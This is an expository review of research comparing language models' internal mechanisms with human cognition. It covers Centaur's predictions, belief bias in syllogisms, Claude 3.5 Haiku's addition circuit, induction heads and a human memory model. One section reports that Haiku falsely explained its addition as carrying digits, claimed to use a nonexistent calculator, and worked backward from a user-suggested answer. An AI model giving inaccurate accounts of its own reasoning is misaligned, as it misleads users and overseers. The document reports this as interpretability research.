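Oh and Gobet also did not run this test on Centaur itself. Their largest models had 8 billion or 14 billion parameters, depending on the family, while Centaur has 70 billion. Centaur was trained similarly, so it probably uses the same information, and Liu and Ding's finding that it did worse with altered text fits this. A direct test would still be useful, since a larger model might be better at inferring what is missing.

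### Changing the order of the trials

A model's predictions could depend on the stimuli and also on the order of trials, even when the order doesn't matter. To test for this, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments, using 50 random orders for each prediction, and checked whether the models' predictions changed.

In one experiment, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets of objects were independent and there was no feedback, so their order carried no information about the next choice. Shuffling the trials hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the other experiment, people chose between payments at different times, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling these trials changed the models' predictions, but it also produced sequences that could not have occurred in the real experiment.

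This is what we would expect if the models use the order of trials only when it matters. It is also evidence that they don't generally copy the most recent response, since that would have made their predictions sensitive to order in both experiments. But the test involved only one experiment of each kind. The stable predictions on the odd-one-out task could also mean that the models largely ignored earlier trials and relied on the three current objects, which is a sensible way to do the task but doesn't require detecting that order is irrelevant.

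### New experiments

The small models predicted new participants in familiar experiments about as well as Centaur did, and with a large enough adapter, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was enough. The exact size needed is uncertain, because Oh and Gobet compared the models with their own rerun of Centaur, whose scores were on average 0.024 worse than the published ones. But size clearly mattered much less than fine-tuning, which improved the scores of the eight main models by an average of 0.188. Going from the smallest to the largest model in a family improved scores by only about 0.02.

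Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were not in the training data. The same eight models scored from 0.79 to 1.03 on these, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on the familiar experiments. On Psych-101, all 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did on the new experiments. This suggests that only part of what the models learn from Psych-101 transfers to new experiments.

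Centaur transfers to new tasks better than would be expected if it relied only on shortcuts. In their study of post-training, Binz and colleagues found that it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did on Psych-201 tasks it had not seen (Cohen's d = 0.28). Its advantage on new participants in familiar experiments was no larger, at about 0.2, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

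Centaur failed on some experiments, which the average does not show. One of the new experiments was another version of the two-step task, with four arrows to choose from. Centaur scored 0.46 on it, worse than the 0.26 scored by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no training on human choices. Oh and Gobet did not investigate the cause. Centaur had adapted easily when Binz and colleagues replaced spaceships with magic carpets, so its knowledge of the task may be tied to features that stayed the same when the story changed.

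### Different ways to use the same information

The tests show that a person's earlier choices help these models predict later ones, and in some tasks those choices alone are enough to beat a domain-specific model. In most tasks, accurate predictions also depend on what the person saw and what happened after each choice, so Centaur does more than continue a pattern of key presses. The instructions add less, probably because the trials often make the task clear.

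But people and models can use the same information in different ways. Many theories of learning assume that a person keeps a running estimate of how well each option pays and adjusts it after every payoff:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

The learning rate α controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.5, the first estimate is 0.5, and a machine pays 1, then 0, then 1. The estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.375, then to 0.6875. The learner has to remember only the latest estimate, not the individual payoffs.

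A system with the whole transcript could get the same result by looking back at all three payoffs and giving more weight to recent ones:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.6875

The last term is the contribution of the starting estimate. The two methods give the same estimate after any sequence of payoffs, even though one needs very little memory and the other needs a complete record. Both would fail if researchers masked the feedback, and both would respond to a change in the order of the payoffs, so neither Oh and Gobet's tests nor a perfect prediction score could distinguish between them.

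Da Pelo and colleagues argue from Centaur's design that it does not learn as people do in the two-step task. Its weights stay fixed during a session, its memory has no human-like limit, and it has no built-in step for combining the likely destination of each spaceship with the value of each planet. The only match they see with human mechanisms is its ability to retain information between a choice and its reward.

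The missing memory limit is a clear difference, and Bowers and colleagues observed its effects. The other two arguments are less conclusive, because a network with fixed weights can still carry a running estimate in its internal activity, and it can learn to combine destinations and values without a programmer building in that step. None of these tests examined Centaur's internal computation, so they don't show whether it does either.

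## Syllogisms, addition and word lists: tasks traced inside the model

Centaur's predictions alone could not show how it uses the information it is given. Researchers have examined the computation inside other language models on three simpler tasks. Some of their evidence is correlational, meaning that a pattern of internal activity accompanies a particular answer. The rest is interventional, meaning that the researchers changed the activity, for example by activation patching, and the answer changed too.

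### Belief bias in syllogisms

A *syllogism* draws a conclusion from two premises about categories. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are, even if the premises are actually false. Suppose all students read and some readers write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", so that it concludes that some students are professors. Psychologists call this tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions *belief bias*.

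*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. People also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. To test language models for the same bias, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new syllogisms and gave them to people and five models, including GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions.

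The models also tended to do better on the individual syllogisms that people did better on, even among syllogisms of the same kind, such as invalid ones with believable conclusions. They were more confident on problems that people answered quickly. Both relationships were weak, judging by the test statistics.

The models' errors matched people's less well on the card selection task. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made this mistake less often, but they were more likely than people to choose a card irrelevant to the rule, such as a K when the rule is about vowels. The models' errors depended partly on how the researchers scored their answers.

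Lampinen and colleagues suggest two origins for the bias. Models may copy bad inferences from human writing. Or models and people may both have learned to rely on believability because it usually helps, since most of what people encounter and most of what models have to predict is believable. The experiments measured only answers and confidence, so they could not distinguish between these origins or show how the models reached their answers.

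### Validity and truth inside the model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied the internal workings of ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They tested the models on 1,280 syllogisms about categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". The table shows how often two of the models called an argument valid when they had to answer immediately.

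| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 97% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 61% |
| Invalid | True | 33% | 9% |
| Invalid | False | 2% | 3% |

Both models were biased, but not quite as people are. People mainly err by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Qwen3-14B seldom did this and mainly erred by rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions. Qwen2.5-32B made both errors, but it also rejected valid arguments with false conclusions more often than it accepted invalid ones with believable conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not give these syllogisms to people, so the human results come from earlier experiments that used other material.

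To see how the models represented validity, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it answered. They averaged the activity preceding "valid" answers and subtracted the average for "invalid" answers. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and activity further along it goes with a stronger tendency to answer "valid". They found a direction for plausibility the same way, by having the models judge whether single statements were true or false.

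The validity and plausibility directions had a *cosine similarity* between about 0.5 and 0.64 in the two models. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The researchers also found a direction for a third task, which used the same words as the syllogisms but asked whether one category included another. Its similarity to the validity direction was only 0.10 to 0.13, so shared vocabulary does not explain the similarity between validity and plausibility. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, belief bias was stronger when the validity and plausibility directions were more similar, but all of this evidence is correlational.

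The researchers then added or subtracted the plausibility direction while a model was judging validity. At some of the later stages (layers) of the model's computation, this often reversed the verdict. Using the validity direction likewise reversed judgments of truth. The researchers also calculated how the model's average activity differed between the two tasks and pushed it towards the pattern for judging validity. This reduced Qwen2.5-32B's bias from 0.35 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means that plausibility has no influence and 1 means that it decides every answer. But accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the intervention mostly spread the errors more evenly instead of improving the model's logic. In Qwen3-14B, bias fell and accuracy rose.

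These interventions show that the model's representation of truth can affect its judgments of validity, but they do not fully establish how this happens in ordinary use. The researchers changed the model's internal activity shortly before the answer, when the model may already be preparing a favourable or unfavourable word. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable, so some of the overlap could be a general tendency to approve. The direction for judging a request harmless pointed slightly away from the direction for validity, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

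### Comparison with theories of the human error

Dual-process theory attributes belief bias to a fast response based on believability, which slower reasoning fails to correct. In 2010, Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued instead that people have a graded sense of how strong an argument is, and need less strength to accept a believable conclusion. The overlapping directions in Qwen fit this second account more easily. If evidence of validity and evidence of truth push activity in much the same direction, a true conclusion brings a weak argument closer to the point where the model calls it valid.

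Other work on models gives some support to a division like the one in dual-process theory. Kim, Valentino and Freitas traced the components that models use for syllogisms and, according to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), found a reasoning mechanism that does not depend on content but is entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a circuit of this kind in which the contamination from world knowledge comes through additional *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Separate components for logic and belief could still produce overlapping directions if both affect the same final verdict. But these components would work during the same pass through the network, whereas dual-process theory describes a fast process and a slow one.

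Written reasoning may be a closer counterpart to the slow process. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the bias fell from 0.35 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.21 to 0.01 in Qwen3-14B. In Kraishan's management scenarios, by contrast, more thinking left biases in place. The results may differ because a syllogism has a definite answer that a model can work out. The overlap between the two directions was about as large with written reasoning as without it, so overlap alone doesn't produce the bias. Working through the premises may give the model enough evidence about validity to outweigh plausibility, but Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test this.

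They suspect that the overlap comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. Training would then do little to teach a model to separate validity from truth. This is a version of the second origin that Lampinen and colleagues proposed, and it could apply to people too. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) still found significant belief bias in most of the models it tested.

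### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers. The model gets the right answer, so the question is whether it gets there as people do, rather than whether a model's human-like errors have a human-like cause, as with syllogisms.

Individual neurons in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's computation using 30 million *features*, most of which are inactive at any one time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6. They could then draw a graph of which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they tested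 their main conclusions by changing activity in Haiku itself.

A child who learns column addition starts on the right. For 36 + 59, the child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. The answer is 95. Haiku follows two main paths at the same time instead:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
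- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which in turn activates features for a sum ending in 5.

Neither path is enough by itself, because the estimate leaves several possible answers and the last digit allows 85, 95, 105 and so on. Together they favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. No step carries a 1, because the estimate already takes both full numbers into account. The single-digit table most resembles human addition, since people also memorise that 6 + 9 is 15.

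This method would sometimes fail differently from column addition. With an estimate of 89, the closest candidate would be 85, which is also what someone would get by forgetting to carry. But an estimate of 101 would lead to 105, and forgetting to carry can't make an answer too large. A large set of wrong answers could therefore help distinguish the two methods, even without access to the model's internal activity.

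The researchers' interventions support the two-path account. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough size disturbed the estimate but left the last-digit path largely intact. However, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which has no obvious explanation.

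The same table entry turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The last digits being added are again 9 and 6. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that Haiku uses the feature to calculate and has not just memorised the answers to addition problems.

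The tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose to publish cases where it worked. Its graphs don't show why the model attends to some earlier tokens and not others, and the researchers chose the names for the features.

### Whether other models add in the same way

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a related method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They report that three other models, all mid-sized, represent numbers along a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. A point's height on the helix can stand for the size of a number, and its position around the circle can stand for the number's last digit. The models appear to add by rotation, as on a clock. On a dial with ten marks, moving 9 marks on from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. Interventions on the helix changed the models' arithmetic, so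 this evidence is also causal.

Some models may do something closer to carrying. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes of a model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether a three-digit addition involved a carry. This evidence is correlational, so the model might contain this information without using it to find the sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) used interventions and found largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. Changing one digit's circuit did not also change the carry, so the researchers think separate components probably handle carries.

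How a model adds may depend on how it reads and writes numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that small models trained only on addition reliably developed circular representations when each answer took several tokens. When the whole answer was one token, several methods worked, and which one a model learned depended partly on chance and the training procedure. A person adding on paper can write the 5 in 95 before working out the tens, but a model that must produce 95 in a single step cannot, which favors working out the size and the last digit together.

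People don't always carry digits when they add, either. To add 36 and 59, many adults would add 60 to 36 and subtract 1, and people can also judge roughly how large a sum should be without calculating it. Some parts of Haiku's method are therefore familiar from human arithmetic, but it seems unusual to get the exact answer by combining a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit.

### The explanation the model gave

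Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It gave the explanation a person would give, that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method Haiku described, which a person would have used.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it developed its own method of adding, which nobody had written down, because that method gave correct predictions. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the method.

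People misreport their reasons too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many examples in a 1977 paper. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the causes of their choices and instead give reasons that seem plausible, much as an outside observer would.

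Haiku's explanation seems to have a similar origin, since it describes how such a problem is usually solved. But the shoppers didn't notice that the position of the stockings influenced them, whereas someone who carries a 1 has to keep it in mind for a moment. People are fairly good at reporting thoughts of this kind, which is why Newell and Simon could learn from a person who talked aloud while solving a puzzle. A person who says "I carried the 1" is therefore probably right, but Haiku's report was false.

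Haiku's written working sometimes matches its internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that when it worked out the square root of 0.64, it took the root of 64, as its working stated. But for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute internally, its working described using a calculator it did not have, and it appeared to be guessing. When a user suggested an answer to a similar problem, it worked backwards from that answer to produce its intermediate steps.

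Researchers disagree about how much access models have to their own computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a genuine report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, among other conditions. Haiku's account of carrying is inaccurate, so it does not qualify. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models can learn to describe some of their own mechanisms, and that privileged access to those mechanisms helps them do so. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a test on judgments about language in which models' apparent advantage at describing themselves came largely from the similarity between models. If a model can describe a similar model as well as it describes itself, a correct self-description need not come from introspection.

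### Word lists and induction heads

Memory for lists allows a closer comparison, because psychologists have a detailed mathematical theory of how people recall them. In a *free recall* experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. They tend to follow one word with another that was near it on the list, a pattern psychologists call *temporal contiguity*. They also move forward through the list more often than backward. After recalling the tenth word, for example, a person is most likely to recall the eleventh next, but the ninth and the twelfth are also more likely than a word from far away.

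Many language models contain attention heads that do something similar. Suppose the text contains the words "light cat table water" and later "cat" again. An *induction head* finds the earlier "cat" and makes the model more likely to produce "table", the word that followed it. This helps with ordinary text because names and phrases recur. If an article has mentioned Marcus Benna, an induction head can supply the surname the next time "Marcus" appears.

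An induction head needs help from an earlier head, and researchers have found two ways for the pair to work in small transformers:

- In the first, the earlier head labels each word with the word before it, so "table" gets the label "after cat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head looks for that label and copies "table".
- In the second, the earlier head acts when "cat" appears again. It finds the first "cat" and retrieves its position in the text. The induction head then uses this position to find the next word.

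Seeing that a head copies the next word does not reveal which method the model uses.

### A theory of human recall in the form of two attention heads

Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, found that the second method closely resembles the *context maintenance and retrieval model*, or CMR, an influential theory of human memory. In this theory, the mind keeps a *context*, a blend of recent experience that changes a little with each new word:

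new context = ρ × old context + β × latest input

The parameter β sets how strongly each new input enters the context, and ρ scales down the existing context so that the total stays the same size. In the simplest case, the input is the latest word.

Suppose β is 0.6 and ρ is 0.8, and a person studies the list "light, cat, table, water, spoon". Memory links each word to the context in place when it appeared. The weight of "cat" in that context is 0.6 when "table" appears, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 when "water" appears and 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384 when "spoon" appears. If the person later recalls "cat", it is therefore a strong cue for "table", a weaker one for "water" and a still weaker one for "spoon".

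This explains the preference for moving forward, because "cat" was not yet part of the context when "light" appeared. People can still move back because recalling "cat" also brings back some of the context in which they first saw it. That context is similar to the context of the words just before and after it.

If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word. Recalling "cat" then leads only to "table", as in an ideal induction head. Human recall corresponds to lower values of β, which also make other nearby words more likely to be recalled.

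The likeness extends to the steps. CMR first uses the current word to retrieve the context linked to its earlier occurrence. In the theory's equations, the result is a sum over all the words studied so far:

retrieved context = Σ (similarity of studied word to current word) × (context linked to studied word)

If different words have a similarity of 0, only the term for the earlier "cat" remains. An attention head makes the same kind of calculation. It compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up the information they hold, giving more weight to the closest matches. CMR then uses the context to retrieve a word by calculating a second sum of the same form. The first sum corresponds to the head that retrieves the position of the earlier "cat", and the second to the induction head that uses this position to find "table".

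The correspondence is exact only for a simplified attention head. A standard head also passes its scores through *softmax*, which turns them into proportions and exaggerates the differences between them. Another difference is that CMR builds its context one word at a time from the previous context, while a transformer can give every token in a prompt a position label at once. Li and colleagues suggest that deeper models might build up something like a context across their layers, but they did not show that any do.

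### Evidence from larger models

Li and colleagues tested whether heads in real language models behave like CMR by measuring how strongly each head attended to the neighbours of an earlier occurrence of the current word. They fitted CMR's parameters to this pattern and compared the fit with that of a bell-shaped curve with the same number of parameters. Across 12 models, the average error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11 with CMR and 1.0 with the curve. The fitted values of β were in a range similar to that for people, and rose early in training as the models became better at predicting repeated text.

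These fits are correlational, and a good fit is not very specific because CMR can reproduce strict order, human free recall and patterns in between with different parameter values. It also fitted a head that attended mostly to the earlier occurrence itself, which would lead a model to repeat "cat" instead of moving on to "table".

Li and colleagues also removed the 10% of heads that fitted CMR best. Language models normally predict a passage better as they see more of it. In most of the models, this benefit shrank more than it did after removing the same number of random heads, so the models use these heads on ordinary text. But the experiment doesn't show that the human-like part of the heads' behaviour matters, because removing a head removes everything it does. Other heads can also take over some of the removed heads' work.

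Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested whether the human pattern appears in a model's output as well as its attention, using versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a word from the middle, and measured the probability of each listed word as the next token. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffled lists so that associations between particular words would cancel out.

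The output did not show the human pattern. Clear peaks were usually on the one word that had followed the repeated word, with no gradual decline on either side. The base version of Mistral tended to repeat the same word again, and Llama showed almost no preference. The strongest peak, in the base version of Gemma, was a probability of only about 7%. But the prompt did not ask the models to recall anything, so low probabilities do not mean they could not.

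The output may be sharper than the attention Li and colleagues measured partly because they measured the scores before softmax. If a head gives three neighbouring words scores of 4, 2 and 1, softmax turns this gradual decline into 84%, 11% and 4% of the attention. CMR also uses softmax to select a word, but with a setting that can make the choice less sharp.

Bajaj and colleagues' interventions confirm that induction heads help models recall words in order. They gave models ten lists of 14 letters, showed each of the first nine twice as an example, and had the models repeat the tenth. The version of Llama tuned to follow instructions moved correctly from one letter to the next 98% of the time. When they removed 50 induction heads, this fell to 28%, compared with 90% when they removed 50 other heads. In the corresponding version of Qwen, removing 50 induction heads reduced the figure from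 97% to zero, while removing 50 other heads did not lower it. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably enough to test.

Bajaj and colleagues cite research linking amnesia after damage to the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, with difficulty recovering the context of an earlier event. This supports the idea that human recall depends on context. But such damage affects much more than a single component of memory, so it cannot test the steps in CMR as precisely as removing an attention head can test an account of a model.

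### How far the likeness goes

Word lists offer the best case so far that people and models share a mechanism, at least when it is described broadly. At that level, both use the current item to find its earlier occurrence, then use what they stored with it to find what came next. The case is weaker for syllogisms, where researchers have found what influences the model's verdict but not a sequence of steps that matches a theory of human reasoning. It is also weaker for addition, where the traced steps differ from the ones people usually report.

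The case for a shared mechanism is weaker when the mechanism is described in more detail. The CMR theory fits human recall well, but human memory may still work differently. Nobody has shown that large language models generally use the method that resembles CMR instead of labelling each word with the one before it. Models and people also have different memory limits, as Centaur's recall of 256 digits showed.

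The likeness may arise because both systems face a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that, if memory is unreliable, linking a word to several neighbours is better than linking it only to the next one. Someone who can't retrieve "table" after "cat" may still reach "water" and continue from there. A transformer keeps an exact copy of its input, so it needs this protection less, but attention to several neighbours might help it predict text that repeats with small changes. To test this, researchers could leave the induction heads in place but restrict their attention to the next word. If the model then became worse at using earlier text, that would show that the human-like spread of attention contributes to this ability.

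## When matching behaviour is evidence of a matching mechanism

For word lists, researchers could compare the steps inside a model with a theory of the steps in people, but usually they have only the answers. Matching answers are stronger evidence of a matching mechanism when a different mechanism would be unlikely to produce them.

### Block's lookup machine

The best-known argument against inferring a mechanism from behaviour is a thought experiment in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers list every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything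 typed so far and prints the next line. Block compared the machine's intelligence to a toaster's, since it would talk like a person without working anything out.

Nobody could build this machine. If the judge could type any of 10,000 messages at each turn, a 20-turn conversation could go 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't affect Block's point about what counts as intelligence, which needed only a machine that is possible in principle. But a real model that replies sensibly in long, unfamiliar conversations cannot have stored all its replies, so it must compute at least some of them.

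But many non-human mechanisms do fit in a computer, such as the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add. A single psychology experiment is also small enough that a lookup table for it can actually be built. Centaur failed to beat one such table at predicting judgments of grammar.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of the machine Block describes, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the right questions should expose it. For example, a judge might ask about this morning's news, which the programmers could not have known when they wrote the list.

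### The ascription fallacy

Da Pelo and colleagues use the term *ascription fallacy* for taking human-level performance as a sign of human-like computation, and then explaining the system's behaviour with theories about people. In the two-step task, for instance, Centaur's choices show the same mixture of strategies as people's. It would be a fallacy to conclude from this that Centaur learns and plans as people do, and then to cite theories of human learning to explain its choices. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict human choices, so its choices should resemble people's whatever its mechanism.

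This objection also applies to some evidence that looks independent of the training. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicts how long people take to make it, but Da Pelo and colleagues point out that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that training fitted to people's choices. A model that exactly matched how often people choose each option would also be most uncertain about the most evenly balanced choices, and people tend to be slower on those. The match in response times therefore adds little evidence beyond the match in choices.

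Da Pelo and colleagues score performance and mechanism separately. On the two-step task, they gave Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure, because they judged from its design that it had just one of four features of human learning. The structural score therefore depends on which theory of human learning is used to choose the features.

Da Pelo and colleagues draw on a broader argument from *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc divide human judgment into seven stages, from perception to values, and argue that language models do something fundamentally different at each. For example, people can notice that they don't know something and withhold judgment, but models, according to the paper, have no internal signal of uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe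 text generation as a random walk in which the model moves from token to token based on learned probabilities and never checks whether a statement is true.

Saying that a model predicts tokens describes its output but not how it computes their probabilities. Haiku used the same features for 6 + 9 in an addition problem and in predicting the year of a journal volume, so a network trained to predict text can also learn to calculate. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a model has some counterpart to a human process.

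Quattrociocchi and colleagues propose some useful experiments. Researchers could check whether a model's conclusions change correctly when causal relationships change, even if familiar associations point the other way, or whether it declines to answer when there is too little evidence. These experiments still test behaviour, so even strong critics of inferring mechanism from behaviour accept that some behaviour is better evidence than other behaviour.

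### Prediction and explanation

A model can also predict behaviour without explaining it. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. Their main reason is that a theory of cognition rules out some results. They point out that no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, or to repeat actions more often because those actions went unrewarded. Centaur could probably learn either pattern if it appeared in the training data, and could learn data that did not come from people. Its success would then show that human choices are regular, but not how people make them.

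Failure would also have been hard to interpret. If Centaur had predicted no better than chance, the fault could have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion weights. This is why Orr and colleagues call the model "not even wrong", a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

They did not test their claim that Centaur could fit non-human data as well. Other researchers could test it by replacing the people in Psych-101 with artificial participants that break known laws of memory and learning, then fine-tuning the same Llama model on their data. If the model learned the invented behaviour as easily as the real behaviour, Centaur's good fit to people would be almost no evidence of a human-like mechanism. If real behaviour were easier to learn, something in Llama must already favour human patterns, although this could simply come from text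 about people in its training data.

Researchers also disagree about how closely a model must resemble a mechanism to explain it. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a strict standard, under which the parts of the model must correspond fairly directly to the parts of the real mechanism, and a looser one, proposed by the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, under which the model can leave out detail. Under either standard, a model that only relates inputs to outputs does not explain the mechanism. Under the looser one, the attention heads that resemble a theory of human recall might help explain memory even though a transformer stores its input quite differently from a brain.

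Researchers may also have to choose between prediction and understanding. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that models which predict the brain more accurately tend to give scientists less understanding of it. An opaque model can still help researchers find an explanation, as Centaur did for product choice.

### Why hard tasks leave fewer possible mechanisms

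The main argument for the inference rests on what Cao and Yamins call the *contravariance principle*: the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Many mechanisms could produce the number 7, but far fewer could recognise a dog from any angle, in any light and when partly hidden. Two systems that both succeed at a hard task are therefore more likely to work alike.

The best evidence comes from vision. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews studies of networks that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Activity inside these networks predicts how neurons in the brain's visual areas respond to images, and networks that recognise objects better tend to predict these responses better. Their early layers also develop detectors for edges at particular angles, which resemble many cells in the first visual area of the cortex. The networks did not learn from brain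 data, although researchers later used a small amount of it to work out which combination of artificial units corresponds to each neuron.

Yamins and Nayebi also proved a version of the principle for simple networks. Two networks can be similar in a loose sense, in which weighted mixtures of one network's units reproduce the activity of the other's, or in a strict sense, in which individual units correspond. Suppose the loose similarity holds exactly at two successive layers. The strict similarity must then hold for at least this share of the units in the earlier layer:

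share of matching units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of them that any network of this design needs for the task. If d is 100 and m is 80, at least 80 units have a counterpart in the other network.

The proof relies on how the units work. In one common type of network, a unit outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold, which puts a kink in its response. Weighted mixtures cannot remove a kink, so if two networks had their kinks in different places, their next layers could not match even loosely. A second theorem shows that if two networks match in their final layer, their earlier layers nearly always match too, provided the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units.

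Nobody knows whether brains or language models are close to minimal, and Yamins and Nayebi leave testing this to future work. They also call the evidence from language models "messier" than that from vision. Layers at similar relative depths in different language models tend to have similar activity, but the network's design and training make a considerable difference. That comparison is also between models, not between a model and a person.

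The principle gives little support for inferring a matching mechanism from a typical psychology experiment, because psychologists deliberately keep their tasks simple, and many mechanisms can choose between two buttons. For this reason, Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to use complex, natural tasks. Adding 36 and 59 is also easy in this sense, which may be why different language models seem to have learned different ways of adding.

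Predicting people across 160 experiments, as Centaur does, is much harder than predicting them in one. But this variety narrows down the possible mechanisms only if the model has to reuse the same limited machinery across experiments. A network with billions of weights may be able to learn a separate shortcut for each one, so inferring a shared mechanism from Centaur's predictions depends heavily on the assumption of minimality.

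The argument also requires the person and the model to face the same problem. In one experiment in Psych-101, people saw colours on a screen and had to press a key for one colour and do nothing for the other, as fast as they could. Centaur instead received lines of text such as "You see colour1 and press nothing". Stopping yourself from pressing a key is much harder than predicting that someone else will stop. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the text version. Convergence is more plausible when a person and a transformer do share a problem, such as using a repeated word to find what followed it earlier.

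### How much a match should change the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts these arguments on a common scale:

new odds of a shared mechanism = old odds × (chance of the match if the mechanism is shared ÷ chance of the match if it is not)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a model shares a particular human mechanism. Suppose also that a model with this mechanism would match people in 90% of experiments. The table shows how much one match should change the researcher's estimate, using invented match rates for a model without the mechanism.

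| Kind of match | Chance of the match without the mechanism | Ratio | New probability of a shared mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trained for it and the model could not have copied it | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| The model could have copied it from text | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Developers trained the model to produce it | 85% | 1.06 | 21% |

In the top row, the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 9/13, or 69%. The other matches are just as close, but they would probably have occurred without a shared mechanism, so they change the odds much less. Orr and colleagues' objection is the extreme case. If Centaur could fit any regular data equally well, the ratio would be 1 and its fit to human data would not change the odds.

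After the first match that the model could have copied, more matches of the same kind add very little evidence, because a model that imitates people in one experiment will probably imitate them in the next. Ten such matches would raise the probability from 20% to 94% only if they were independent, so that their ratios multiplied to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A single match that imitation would not predict can be stronger evidence than many of these.

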